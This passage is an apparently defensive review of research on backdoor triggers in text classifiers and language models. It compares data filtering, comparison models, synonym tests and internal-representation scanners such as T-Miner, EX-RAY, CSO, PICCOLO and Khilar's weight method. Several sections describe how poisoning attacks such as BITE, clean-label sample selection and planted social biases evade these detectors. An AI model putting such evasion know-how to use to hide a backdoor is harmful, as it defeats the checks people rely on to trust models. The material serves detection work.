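| QNLI | sentence | 100% | 5.2% | 4.2% |

In every row, retraining brought the success rate down to roughly the level of a clean model. On OLID the rate was still 33%, but a clean model has the same rate because it misses a lot of offensive language, so the 33% doesn't show that the backdoor survived. The filter worked about as well when the triggers were common words.

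Deletion is less precise when the trigger consists of ordinary words. Filtering by individual words removed no clean texts for the rare tokens in SST-2, but it removed 24.6% of them for "I watched this movie", presumably because so many reviews contain "movie" or "this". A reviewer who has found the full phrase can delete only the texts that contain it. But counting only word pairs would be a mistake, because a rare token inserted at a random position has a different neighbour each time. When He and colleagues did that, the rare-token attack still had a success rate of 100%.

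Deleting most of the poisoned texts may not remove the backdoor. He and colleagues also tested an attack that rewrites texts to fit an unusual sentence structure. On AG News, the filter caught 92.8% of the rewritten texts. The ones it missed made up only about 2% of the filtered training set, but the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time after retraining. If a flip rate stays high after retraining, the reviewer should look for variants of the phrase among the remaining texts before clearing the word.

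These attacks were also easy to spot because He and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data. If a new word appears only in n poisoned texts, all with the target label, and the labels are balanced, its z is √n. Their version of SST-2 has 67,349 texts, so a new word added to every poisoned text would have a z of about 116. Words unrelated to the labels have z-scores with a standard deviation of 1, and real correlations only widen the spread. A new word would therefore have to appear in at least 324 poisoned texts to reach a cut-off of 18 standard deviations. The cut-off would miss "seriously" in the 181-text attack, which has a z of about 12, and any trigger planted in 17 texts.

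He and colleagues tried lower poisoning rates only with the sentence-structure attack. When they poisoned 1% of SST-2, the word filter missed 17% of the poisoned texts. After retraining, the attack succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 17% on a clean model.

### Trying the word on comparison models

A reviewer without the training data can insert the suspicious word into the same texts and run them through other models that do the same task. A bias learned from public data should also appear in other models trained on those data, while a word someone planted in one model should have no special effect on the others.

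The second expectation held for Raghuram and colleagues' three single-word triggers. They compared each poisoned model to one trained on the same reviews without the poison, and to the original Flan-T5:

| Trigger | Poisoned model | Same training without poison | Original Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously | 93.9% | 6.6% | 14.0% |
| Honestly | 71.4% | 8.2% | 9.3% |
| Xylophone | 84.8% | 8.9% | 17.2% |

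These flip rates come from test reviews and include the models' ordinary errors, so each model needs its own baseline, measured with harmless words. The test reviews should also be new to all the models. On its training reviews, the unpoisoned model had a flip rate of only 0.12% for "seriously", because it had already learned their labels.

A comparison model only has to be free of the suspect model's trigger. It can be too inaccurate to replace the suspect, and it can even have a backdoor of its own, because two unrelated attackers are unlikely to pick the same word. Raghuram and colleagues object that a person who has a known clean model can simply use it instead of the suspect one, but this applies only if the comparison model is both clean and accurate enough to do the suspect's job.

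The expectation that natural biases will recur is less reliable. The natural triggers that Tao and colleagues moved between models mostly kept working, but those were image models. Song and colleagues' text triggers were somewhat less effective on a different architecture, so a natural trigger may be much weaker in a comparison model.

Suppose each comparison model has a 70% chance of reproducing a natural trigger. If these chances are independent, three models will all fail to reproduce it only 2.7% of the time. But they aren't independent if the bias comes from an accident of the suspect model's training run, such as the order of the training texts. Such a bias may not recur in any other model, so the reviewer could easily mistake it for a planted word. Retraining on the same data with different random settings would reveal the mistake, but that requires access to the data.

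Comparison models can also have the same backdoor if they were trained on the same poisoned data. He et al. trained four models, two versions of BERT and two of the related model RoBERTa, on the same poisoned SST-2 data. The sentence-structure attack succeeded between 94.8% and 95.9% of the time on all four. A reviewer who compared these models would wrongly conclude that the effect was a natural bias.

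Further training on clean data may not make a model independent of the poisoned model it came from. Raghuram and colleagues took a model with the trigger "Tell me seriously." and trained it further on 20,000 clean Yelp reviews. The trigger's success rate fell from 85% to 11% on Yelp reviews and from 73% to 13% on IMDb reviews, but only from 99% to 86% on SST-2, the dataset they had poisoned. After 100,000 clean reviews, it was still 53% on SST-2. A reviewer should therefore include texts of the kind the suspect model was trained on in any test.

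There is a tension in choosing comparison models. Models that resemble the suspect are more likely to reproduce its natural biases, but they are also more likely to share its backdoor. It helps to use several models that have different things in common with it:

- If the word also works on models with a different dataset and a different pre-trained model, it is probably a bias that is common in the language or the task.
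- If it works only on models trained on the same dataset, that dataset is the cause. The word could be an accident of how people collected the texts, or someone could have poisoned them.
- If it works only on models built on the same pre-trained model, the cause lies there, and again it could be natural or planted.
- If it works on no other model, it is either planted or a peculiarity of the suspect.

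A comparison model can also fail to learn a backdoor that is present in its data. In *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, BERT and RoBERTa learned to classify every positive SST review as negative when it contained "He is a powerful actor". An LSTM trained on the same data never learned to do this, even with 15% of the texts poisoned. Relying on a single comparison model of an older type would therefore be unwise.

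### Synonyms

Measurements show that testing a word's synonyms often fails to distinguish a learned association from a memorized trigger. In theory, synonyms should usually work too if the model learned an association, and have no effect if it merely memorized the trigger.

Raghuram and colleagues planted the trigger "Give your honest opinion." and then replaced "honest" with other words. With "truthful", the phrase still flipped 99.7% of negative SST-2 reviews and 96.4% of negative IMDb reviews. "Sincere" worked almost as well, and "candid" flipped 95.6% and 74.1%. The rest of the phrase explains some of this, since "Give your opinion" alone flipped 64.5% and 24.2%, but the synonyms added a great deal on IMDb.

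When the trigger was "tell me seriously", replacing "seriously" with "earnestly" flipped 97.5% of predictions on SST-2, and "sincerely" flipped 90.7%, but "solemnly" flipped only 16.3%. The paper's text lists "solemnly" as a successful substitute, which contradicts its figures. The original phrase flipped about 10% of a clean model's predictions.

The experiments with "He is a powerful actor" found even broader effects. With 10% of the IMDb reviews poisoned, BERT classified every positive test review as negative when a substitute such as "dependable" or "likeable" replaced "powerful". The paper takes this as evidence that the model learned a general bias. A simpler explanation is that the model reacted to "He is a … actor" and largely ignored the adjective. Testing the sentence without an adjective would have helped to settle this, but the paper reports no such test.

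With 5% poisoning, the results have no clear pattern. These are the shares of positive IMDb reviews that flipped when the researchers replaced the planted adjective with "robust":

| Planted adjective | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| strong | 21% | 79% |
| powerful | 100% | 49% |
| capable | 0% | 0% |
| vigorous | 0% | 100% |

Nearly all of the paper's flip rates are multiples of 1/33, so the test sets probably contained only 33 reviews. Such a small sample makes the individual figures imprecise, but it can't explain a difference between 0% and 100%. Whether a planted trigger spreads to a synonym seems to depend on details that a reviewer can't predict.

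A synonym that works is therefore weak evidence of a natural bias, and one that fails is weak evidence of an attack, since an accidental trigger such as "tomatoes" may have no related words that share its effect. The test is more useful if the reviewer also tries the synonyms on a comparison model. If they work there too, the whole family of words probably reflects a natural bias.

### Position, repetition and spelling

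Raghuram and colleagues planted "tell me seriously" in different positions and then tested it in different positions on SST-2:

| Position in training | Tested at the end | Tested at the start | Tested at random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| End | 99% | 68% | 35% |
| Start | 92% | 93% | 44% |
| After the tenth word | 97% | 96% | 83% |
| Random | 70% | 69% | 64% |

A scan that inserts words at random positions could badly underestimate the effect of a trigger that the attacker always put at the end of the text. Testing each suspicious word at both the start and the end avoids most of this problem.

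A word is somewhat more suspicious if its effect depends strongly on its position, since people use most words in many positions. But some harmless words also have a usual position, such as "overall" at the start of a concluding sentence. Raghuram and colleagues didn't run the same test on ordinary sentiment words, so it's unclear how much natural triggers depend on position.

Repetition should affect naturally biased words and planted triggers differently. In naive Bayes, each copy of a word adds the same push. Under the normal model from the discussion of flip rates, a word with a push of 2 flips 2% of the resistant texts when it appears once, 50% when it appears twice and 98% when it appears three times. A strong planted trigger has nearly its full effect the first time it appears. In a neural network, each copy won't add exactly the same push, and a weak backdoor may also need several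 copies, as Kurita and colleagues' attack on the spam filter did. It's best to measure the margin after each copy, because the flip rate stops rising once every text has flipped.

Spelling variants are harder to interpret. A misspelling such as "seriuosly" splits into different tokens, which may disable a memorized trigger but may also weaken a natural association. If the variant keeps the same token, as "youngish" might keep "young", either kind of trigger could survive. Neither Raghuram and colleagues nor the study of "powerful actor" tested repetition or spelling, so these are predictions.

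### The word in ordinary sentences

Testers should also try the word in sentences where it belongs, such as "He takes his job seriously". They can test sentiment words by negating them. "Not awful" should push a review towards "negative" less than "awful" does, whereas a trigger that works in any context should be just as strong after "not".

Another option is to collect new reviews that already contain the word and have the source label. If a planted word works anywhere in a text, the model should misclassify most of these reviews. A model with a natural bias should make fewer mistakes, because it learned from reviews in which people used the word normally. If the model classifies nearly all of them correctly, but inserting the word flips its prediction on 90% of other reviews, the trigger may depend on the word's position or on a longer phrase.

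## Measurements inside the model that separate the two cases

Two words can flip the label on the same number of texts and still work differently inside the model. "Awful" may make a positive review look like an ordinary negative one to the classifier, while a planted "cf" may change the label without making the review look negative in any other way. Someone with the model's weights can look for such differences.

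A neural network processes a text in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, the text's representation at that layer, and the model computes the label scores from the last one. Researchers who build automatic scanners examine these representations because their scanners would otherwise flag natural triggers in clean models as backdoors. Most of a scanner's work is finding candidate words, so a reviewer who already has a ranked list can skip the search and run only the final test on those words.

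### Words that stand apart

Azizi and colleagues observed that clean classifiers also have phrases that flip most texts, so their scanner, T-Miner, doesn't flag a model for a high flip rate alone. Their hypothesis is that a planted trigger also has an unusual representation in the last hidden layer, just before the label scores. The scanner works in five steps:

1. A text generator learns to change strings of random words until the classifier gives them the target label. A penalty on variety makes it reuse the same few additions.
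2. T-Miner inserts each addition into 200 random strings with the source label and keeps the additions that flip at least 60% of them.
3. It makes 1,000 random phrases of similar length that the classifier assigns to the target label.
4. It records the last hidden layer for both groups and compresses the numbers into the few combinations that account for 95% of the variation.
5. A clustering algorithm groups the points that lie close together. If any addition lies outside every group, T-Miner flags the model.

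The procedure needs no real texts and no clean model. In the main test, it flagged all 240 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3 of 240 clean ones, across five tasks that included sentiment, hate speech and news topics. Azizi and colleagues examined 1,100 models, but their reported accuracy of 98.75% refers only to these 480. The accuracy calculated from the counts is 99.4%.

The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the task. All three false alarms came from the 40 clean restaurant-review models, where combinations of strong praise looked like outliers. In a separate test on Enron emails, T-Miner flagged 16 of 40 clean spam filters, which is a 40% false-alarm rate for a reviewer who wants to know whether someone planted a word. Azizi and colleagues call these flags an unexpected benefit, because the filters are fragile and random changes to an email often change their answers.

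The choice of comparison phrases may explain some of these errors. A random phrase that the classifier labels "positive" usually contains only weak evidence, so "delicious wonderful perfect" may lie far from the phrase simply because these words are much more positive. The distance then reflects the strength of the evidence as well as whether it comes from a backdoor. A reviewer could instead compare a suspicious word with other strong words from the same ranked list. A planted word should have no close neighbours there, whereas a natural word like "awful" should be close to "dreadful".

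Nobody seems to have tested exactly this, but Azizi and colleagues did something similar. To detect triggers made of very common words, they ran the outlier test directly on the most frequent 5% of words in three datasets. The test found an outlier in every backdoored model and in none of the 40 clean ones.

Testing a suspicious word in combination with others also helps. Azizi and colleagues trained 30 backdoored models with an extra penalty that pulled the trigger's representation towards those of ordinary phrases. The trigger was no longer an outlier, but combinations of its words with other words still were, and T-Miner flagged all 30 models.

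### Features that separate the labels

Being unusual is only indirect evidence that a word was planted. A more direct test is to check whether the word changes the prediction in the same way that real target-label texts differ from source-label texts. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) developed such a test for image classifiers. In one of its examples, a small patch over the top left corner makes a clean model label 78% of hummingbird photos as juncos, another kind of bird. The patch looks something like a junco's eyes and beak, and it works because it contains features that the model legitimately uses to tell the two birds apart.

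EX-RAY measures this by swapping numbers between representations. It looks for the smallest set of features for which two things are true: copying their values from target examples into source examples changes the prediction to the target label, and copying them the other way changes it back. The result is a mask, M₁, with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature. The program then repeats the search with source examples before and after someone adds the trigger, which gives a second mask, M₂. The overlap between the two is:

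overlap = sum of min(M₁, M₂) ÷ the smaller of (sum of M₁, sum of M₂)

If M₁ adds up to 6, M₂ to 4, and their shared part to 3, the overlap is 3/4. EX-RAY classifies the trigger as natural if the overlap exceeds a set threshold. Otherwise, it swaps the two masks and classifies the trigger as natural if each mask changes more than 80% of the predictions as intended.

Swapping features in both directions matters because a trigger can work by suppressing evidence for the source label without adding any for the target. Copying features only from target to source examples could miss this suppression.

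Liu and colleagues applied the test to triggers that another scanner, ABS, had found. All the models in this table are image classifiers, and most come from the TrojAI competition:

| Models | Backdoored models flagged, before and after EX-RAY | Clean models flagged, before and after EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygon triggers | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 |
| Round 2, colour-filter triggers | 260 → 204 of 276 | 293 → 32 of 552 |
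| Round 3, polygon triggers | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 |
| Round 3, colour-filter triggers | 213 → 149 of 252 | 334 → 39 of 504 |
| Round 4, polygon triggers | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 |
| Round 4, colour-filter triggers | 331 → 242 of 361 | 376 → 46 of 504 |
| ImageNet, patch triggers | 7 → 7 of 7 | 7 → 0 of 17 |

The EX-RAY paper reports that its method removes 78% to 100% of the false alarms but misses 0% to 30% more backdoors. The best figures, 100% and 0%, come from the 24 ImageNet models. In the competition models, EX-RAY removed 78% to 91% of the false alarms but wrongly cleared 15% to 30% of the backdoored models that ABS had caught. A reviewer who dismissed words on this evidence alone would run a considerable risk of missing a backdoor.

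Two of the errors show where the hypothesis fails. In one clean model, the two classes were road signs that looked almost the same, so a small arbitrary smudge could flip the prediction. The smudge resembled neither sign, and EX-RAY classified it as a planted trigger. In one backdoored model, the signs differed mainly in having a red or a white border, and the attacker's trigger happened to be a red polygon. EX-RAY classified it as natural.

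A simpler measure, the distance between the representations of triggered examples and real target examples, works less well. A natural trigger should give a smaller distance than a planted one, but in one pair of models the distance was 0.74 for the natural trigger and 0.59 for the planted one. Across the round 2 models with polygon triggers, this measure was 78% accurate, compared with 88% for EX-RAY.

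Liu and colleagues also found that planted triggers may be easier to train away. They retrained five clean and five backdoored models on images that contained the trigger but had the correct label. This raised the average size a trigger needed to work from 19 to 97 pixels on the backdoored models, and from 26 to 60 on the clean ones. The clean models also lost more accuracy, 2.8 points compared with 1.0. For text, a reviewer could retrain a copy of the classifier on correctly labelled texts that contain the suspicious word, and check whether that word's flip rate falls faster than that of a word such as "awful". Ten image models are too few to tell how well this would work.

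EX-RAY's arithmetic doesn't require images. With BERT, the features could be the 768 numbers that the standard version computes for a text before it computes the label scores. However, Reese and colleagues found that methods which worked on images in the TrojAI programme often failed on language and took a lot of work to adapt. The results in the table are therefore a reason to try the test on text, but they don't show how often it would be right.

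### Movement in the target label's own direction

Li and colleagues developed a similar test for language models used as classifiers. They call it class subspace orthogonalization, or CSO. It combines M, the average margin that remains after someone inserts a word, with a penalty for moving texts in the direction of real target-label texts:

C(w) = average over x and y of cos( φ(x + w) − φ(x), φ(y) − φ(x) )

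J(w) = M(w) + λ × C(w)

Here x is a text with the source label, y is a text with the target label, and φ is the representation at one chosen layer. The difference φ(x + w) − φ(x) is the movement from inserting the word w, and φ(y) − φ(x) is the movement that would turn x into a real target-label text. The cosine is 1 if the two movements point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. λ is the penalty's weight, and words with a low J are the most suspicious.

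In the poisoned film-review model discussed earlier, with "Tell me seriously." as the trigger and a λ of 50, the penalty moves "seriously" from 830th to 2nd place:

| Word | M | C | Rank by M | Rank by J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 1 | 2,354 |
| MUST | 0.422 | 0.213 | 5 | 724 |
| empowered | 0.424 | 0.389 | 6 | 6,854 |
| infectious | 0.437 | 0.238 | 7 | 554 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 830 | 2 |

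"Effective" has a J of 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6, and "seriously" has a J of 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8. The penalty accounts for nearly all of this difference. M can only range from −1 to 1, so with a λ of 50, a difference of 0.04 in C outweighs any possible difference in M. The ranking by J is therefore mostly a ranking by C. (The published values don't reproduce every rank. Based on them, "MUST" should come before "infectious".)

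A reviewer shouldn't rely on J alone, because a word that hardly affects the predictions can also have a low C. It is better to calculate M and C separately for the ranked words and look for one with a strong effect but an unusually low C. With 1,000 words and 50 source texts, this takes 50,000 runs of the model, plus 50 on the original texts.

Words of similar strength are also a better baseline for C than zero, because both movements start from the same text, which tends to make the cosine positive even for words unrelated to the label. The ten strongest words in the poisoned model have C values between 0.213 and 0.389, all at least twice that of "seriously".

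The contrast is clearer for the whole phrase. Li and colleagues plotted the cosine for every pair of source and target texts. The most common values were clearly positive for several of the strongest natural phrases, but slightly negative for "Tell me seriously". That phrase makes the model answer "positive" without making its representation of the review resemble that of a positive review.

The definition of the direction matters a great deal. Li and colleagues also tried a simpler penalty that compares the word's movement with φ(y) rather than with the path from x to y, and it was far less effective (see the detection results below).

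### How well the penalty works

CSO needs a layer and a value for λ, and Li and colleagues choose both without using a model known to be clean. They make 20 copies of the suspect model, train ten further on clean texts, and plant the meaningless trigger "nb cf" in the other ten. They choose the layer where this trigger has the most negative cosines, and the λ with which CSO finds it most often while raising false alarms on fewer than 10% of the copies trained on clean texts.

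If the suspect model already has a backdoor, the ten supposedly clean copies probably have it too. An alarm on one of them would be correct, but the procedure would count it as false and might choose a λ that hides the real trigger. The detection results suggest this did little harm in practice.

The scanner builds phrases word by word, keeping the 20 candidates with the lowest J at each length. It uses J only for this search. With two labels, it makes the final decision by applying the alarm rule described earlier to the average M of the five best candidates for each label. With at least five labels, it checks whether one label's average M is an outlier.

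Li and colleagues tested the method with two triggers, "Tell me seriously" and "mb", and with both dirty-label and clean-label poisoning. They used Flan-T5-small on SST-2, which has two labels, at a low and a high poisoning rate. They used Qwen3-4B on Yahoo Answers questions from seven topics, at a high rate. They counted a backdoored model as detected only if the scanner also named the correct target label.

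| Method | SST-2: backdoored models found (of 80) | SST-2: clean models flagged (of 10) | Yahoo: backdoored models found (of 40) | Yahoo: clean models flagged (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO with real words | 77 | 0 | 38 | 1 |
| CSO with continuous search | 71 | 1 | 35 | 2 |
| Simpler penalty | 34 | not given | 23 | 5 |
| M without a penalty | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| PICCOLO | 54 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DBS | 21 | 7 | 15 | 9 |

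The continuous search optimizes points in the space of word vectors instead of trying real words. It can't identify the trigger, but it took 20 minutes for a small model, compared with 1,400 minutes for the search through real words.

The penalty helps most with triggers made of ordinary words. On Yahoo, CSO recovered 55 of the 60 words in the planted copies of "Tell me seriously", while ranking by M alone recovered 13. Both methods found "mb" in all 20 models that contained it, so the penalty helps little when a reviewer is looking for a single meaningless token.

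These results are strong, but they come from the method's developers, who also ran the competing scanners. Two of them, David Miller and George Kesidis, are also affiliated with a company, Anomalee Inc. The test included only 10 clean models, so even with no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26%. Those models differed only in the random sample of training texts, so they are less varied than the classifiers a reviewer would meet in practice.

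The method can fail when the trigger itself is evidence for the target label. Li and colleagues planted "magnificent" as the trigger in ten sentiment classifiers, and the search through real words found the backdoor in all of them. When the trigger was "fabulous magnificent", the search found the backdoor in none out of ten. The single word must have gained some effect beyond its ordinary meaning that the penalty didn't remove. For the two-word trigger, either little of this extra effect was left or the penalty suppressed it along with the words' positive meaning.

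### Strong reactions to a single word

PICCOLO (2022), which several of the EX-RAY researchers developed, first uses trigger inversion to find likely words and then checks how discriminative the model is for them. A model is discriminative for a word if it clearly distinguishes texts that contain the word from texts that don't. An ordinary sentiment classifier must recognize criticism in many forms, so it has little need to single out one word, whereas a backdoored classifier must detect its trigger in any context.

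PICCOLO's developers tested it on 3,839 models, and Li and colleagues later compared its performance on newer ones. It flagged none of their 20 clean models, but it found 54 of 80 backdoored models on SST-2 and only 1 of 40 on Yahoo, which had seven labels. In those tests, an alarm from PICCOLO was good evidence of a backdoor, but the lack of an alarm was weak evidence that a model was clean, especially on Yahoo.

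It isn't clear whether the discriminativity check would correctly rule out a backdoor when given an accidental trigger such as "tomatoes". Tao and colleagues used PICCOLO only to generate such triggers, which doesn't show how the check would classify them. A clean model that has learned a strong association with one neutral word could also react sharply to it.

AttenTD, the detector that Lyu and colleagues introduced in 2022, is based on attention. In a model like BERT, each token's new representation mixes information from all the tokens in the text, and attention weights determine how much each contributes. BERT computes many sets of these weights in parallel, in units called attention heads. Lyu and colleagues observed that in backdoored models, some heads shift their attention to the trigger when it appears, regardless of the rest of the text.

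A reviewer can insert the suspicious word into a few dozen texts, insert a harmless word at the same positions, and record how much attention each word receives in each head. If the suspicious word is a backdoor trigger, it should receive far more attention than the harmless word in at least a few heads, across texts on very different subjects.

The comparison should also include strong natural words such as "awful", since attending to them helps a classifier identify sentiment. AttenTD and Wang's similar detector used only neutral words as candidates, so the published tests don't show whether attention can distinguish a planted trigger from a strong sentiment word.

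The idea seems to work beyond BERT. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that another scanner from the same year, which searches for phrases that capture attention, detected 36 of 41 backdoored language models with no false alarms.

### Traces in the fine-tuned weights

Khilar's method can identify part of a trigger without running the suspect model. It compares the model's weights with those of a clean model that started from the same base. If fine-tuning made the suspect model respond to a particular token, the changes to its early-layer weights should affect that token unusually strongly.

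For each token k, the method calculates how much the change in the weights affects it:

σ(k) = average length of ΔW x(k)

ΔW is the difference between the two models' weights, and x(k) is the token's typical representation at that layer, which the reviewer measures once on the base model. The average is over the sets of weights that receive the token's representation.

These raw values are almost useless, because fine-tuning changes the effect on some tokens more than on others whatever the task. In two unrelated clean models, the values had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's value with its average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) over pairs of clean models:

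z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) ÷ s(k)

The method takes each token's highest z across several early layers and reports the top token with at least three characters, all letters. In a test of three triggers, it found a trigger token for all three with this standardization and for none without it.

Khilar tested the method on small language models that answer questions about capital cities. After a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", the models agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested. The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", which resembled the trigger but were followed by correct answers. In all 14 ordinary backdoored models, the method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. Some models shared a trigger, so the 14 models had six different triggers among them.

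The decoys are a weaker test than they appear. "Quartz" and "ledger" each appear in three of the six phrases that could precede a question, while a word such as "tally" appears in only one. If the phrases are equally common, the trigger words appeared three times as often in the model's training data as words that occur only in decoys, so ranking words by frequency might also have put them first.

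One of Khilar's control experiments suggests that frequency isn't the whole explanation. With "Zenith protocol:" as the trigger and the base model as the reference, "protocol" ranked between 1st and 5th in three backdoored models. It ranked 107th in a counterpart trained to answer honestly throughout.

To use this method on a film-review classifier, a reviewer would need the original base model and at least six clean models fine-tuned from it. Khilar found that the clean models don't have to perform the same task as the suspect model. But a reviewer who wants to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones should probably use clean models trained on film reviews. If the clean models had learned something unrelated, "awful" might stand out because only the suspect model had learned to judge films. Khilar's experiments don't cover this case because they involve question answering, not classification.

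A high z shows that fine-tuning left a trace connected with the word, but not that this trace causes the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The method also ranked a trigger token first in one model whose backdoor no longer worked. The reviewer therefore still needs the flip rate to know whether the word affects predictions.

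All the models in the main tests had about half a billion parameters or fewer. Reese and colleagues report that methods based on weights work best on small models when clean models are available for comparison, and become much less effective on large, complex models. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the method can keep it from detecting the trigger without weakening the backdoor.

### What each test needs

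All of these tests require access to the model's weights or internal calculations, so a reviewer who can only send texts to an online service can't use them. They differ in what else they need:

| Method | What should distinguish a planted trigger | Clean texts | Clean models | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Miner | Its representation is an outlier | None | None | Small text classifiers |
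| EX-RAY | It uses few of the features that separate the labels | A few per label | None | Image classifiers |
| CSO | It doesn't move texts towards real target-label texts | A small labelled set | None, but 20 retrained copies of the suspect | Language models used as classifiers |
| PICCOLO | The model clearly registers its presence | A small set | None | Text classifiers |
| AttenTD | It attracts attention in any context | A small set | None | BERT classifiers |
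| Khilar's method | Fine-tuning changed how the model processes it | None | The base model and at least six fine-tuned ones | Question-answering models |

The column for clean models doesn't count clean models that a developer may use to set thresholds. Li and colleagues point out that to set thresholds, many earlier detectors need models already known to be clean or poisoned. A reviewer who has only one model can avoid fixed thresholds by comparing the suspicious word with other words from the same ranked list.

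### Where the hypotheses conflict

The methods can give different results for words that are evidence for the target label. EX-RAY and CSO treat similarity to the target label as a sign of a natural trigger, so they tend to classify words such as "masterpiece" as natural. This is usually right, but it also helps an attacker hide a backdoor by using praise as the trigger, as with "fabulous magnificent". T-Miner can make the opposite error, flagging combinations of strong praise in a clean model because they look so different from random phrases.

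The result for an accidental trigger like "tomatoes" is harder to predict. If the model learned to treat "tomatoes" as criticism, the word would move reviews in much the same direction as "awful", and CSO would probably classify it as a natural bias. If the model learned a separate shortcut for it, the word would look planted. EX-RAY made this mistake with the smudge on the road sign. Nobody seems to have applied either test to "tomatoes", although the result would be very informative.

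The choice of layer can also change the answer. Classifiers usually compute label scores as weighted sums of the numbers in the last layer. Any word that flips a prediction, natural or planted, must therefore move the text's representation in the direction that raises the target label's score relative to the source label's. In the last layer, natural and planted words can differ only in how they move the representation in other directions. They can differ more freely in earlier layers, which is one reason to measure C at several layers before drawing a conclusion.

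EX-RAY and CSO depend on nearly the same assumption, so they will often make the same mistakes. If both clear a word, the second result adds little to the first. Attention and weight changes depend less on whether a word resembles the target label. A word of praise that CSO clears is worth rechecking if it attracts far more attention than similar words, or if fine-tuning changed how the model processes it much more than in clean film-review models.

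## Attacks that look like bias, and whether the two can be told apart in principle

The checks described so far rely on signs that distinguish a planted trigger from a natural bias, such as false labels, an odd token or a word that stands alone in the ranked list. An attacker can avoid many of these signs. Some researchers argue that without assumptions about the data, nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural one.

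### A bias spread over ordinary words

*BITE* (Gupta, Yan and Ren, 2022) builds a backdoor from many ordinary words, such as "just", "really", "even" and "film", rather than a single strong trigger. The attack rewrites a small share of the target-label training texts so that these words become more common under that label. A language model proposes the changes, which keeps the sentences fairly natural, and the labels stay the same. To use the backdoor, the attacker works several of the words into a text.

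With 1% of the training texts poisoned, the attack succeeded on 62.8% of negative SST-2 reviews, 79.1% of hateful forum posts and 47.6% of tweets given to an emotion classifier. It did not lower accuracy on clean SST-2 reviews. The success rates include ordinary errors, and the rewriting may have changed the meaning of some texts, since human raters gave them only 0.78 for keeping their original label.

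A vocabulary scan is likely to miss this attack because it tests one word at a time. In the earlier example with normally distributed margins, inserting a word that multiplies the odds by 1.86 flips 19% of the texts with label A, compared with 7% when nothing is inserted. Inserting six such words together flips 99%, if their effects add up as they do in naive Bayes.

Looking up the words in the training data can also mislead a reviewer, because the texts are varied and correctly labelled, which would normally point to a natural bias. The counts are also unremarkable. SST-2 has 6,920 training reviews in this experiment, so 1% is 69. If a word already occurs 200 times under each label and the attacker adds it to all 69 reviews, its z is only 3.2. Even a word that occurs nowhere else would reach 8.3, far below the cut-off of 18 standard deviations that He and colleagues used.

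Comparing the counts with those in other collections of film reviews should work better. It would be odd if "just" leaned towards "positive" in one collection and not in three others. Gupta and colleagues concede that developers who inspect word distributions may notice the attack. But the attack favours words that already lean towards the target label, so a clean comparison model may also react to them. The reviewer would have to compare how strongly the two models react, ideally after inserting several of the suspicious words together.

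Gupta and colleagues tested six defences on SST-2 with 5% of the texts poisoned. One of them, DeBITE, is their own:

| Defence | What it does | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.2% | 91.7% |
| DeBITE | Deletes words with a z above 3 from the training texts | 56.7% | 90.8% |
| ONION | Deletes words that make an incoming text less predictable | 60.3% | 88.4% |
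| STRIP | Rejects incoming texts based on how changing words affects the prediction | 62.9% | 90.5% |
| RAP | Works on the same principle as STRIP | 63.2% | 87.8% |
| BKI | Deletes training texts that contain suspicious keywords | 65.3% | 91.5% |
| CUBE | Deletes training texts with unusual representations | 66.2% | 91.7% |

None of these defenses comes close to stopping the attack. Gupta and colleagues suggest that CUBE fails because poisoned texts have unusual representations only when their labels are false. They left scanners that examine the trained model to future work. CSO and EX-RAY might well fail to flag these words, because the model has learned them as ordinary evidence for the label.

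### Correct labels in the poisoned texts

Clean-label attacks are usually weaker than dirty-label ones because the poisoned texts already contain evidence for their label, so the model can learn to predict it with less reliance on the trigger. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, strengthened these attacks by poisoning the texts that were hardest for a separate model to classify correctly. Across 48 combinations of model, dataset and attack, this raised the average success rate from 42% with randomly chosen texts to 68%.

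The real gain is probably smaller. In six of the combinations, the attack with random texts never succeeded, and the model's accuracy was exactly 86.0% on hate speech or about 50% on film reviews. The model probably gave every text the same label because training had failed. Without those six, the averages are 48% and 68%.

Checking the training texts for false labels doesn't help against these attacks, but searching for repeated phrases can. Two of the four attack types insert a fixed sentence or fixed tokens. Poisoning 2% of the IMDb training set this way would affect 450 reviews, and a phrase that occurred only in those reviews would have a z-score of 21. At the same rate, the z-score would be 12 on the smaller SST-2. The other two attack types rewrite texts in a particular style or sentence structure, so a scan for trigger words may find nothing.

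Kirci and Gursoy didn't test any defences. Their way of choosing texts might leave a trace, because the texts that contain the trigger should be unusually hard for a clean comparison model to classify. If 138 positive reviews share a phrase and the comparison model classifies most of them as negative, chance is a poor explanation. This check seems worth trying, although it would also pick out harmless phrases that people use in mixed reviews.

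### A planted social bias

*Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* planted the sentence "He is a powerful actor" in an attempt to make the model associate strong male actors with negative reviews. A reviewer who noticed the effect might treat it as a fairness problem that came from the data, like the one with the word "gay" in Google's toxicity classifier. The earlier results with synonyms suggest that trying related adjectives won't show whether the bias was planted or came from the data.

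Rewording the whole sentence is more informative. After 10% of the training texts were poisoned, a paraphrasing program reworded the test reviews, including the planted sentence. On IMDb, the share of reviews whose label flipped fell from 100% to 13% for BERT and 11% for RoBERTa. On SST, it fell from 100% to 24% and 7%. A bias learned from many different sentences should survive rewording better. But the test isn't reliable for every model, because an LSTM trained on IMDb still flipped the labels of all the paraphrased reviews.

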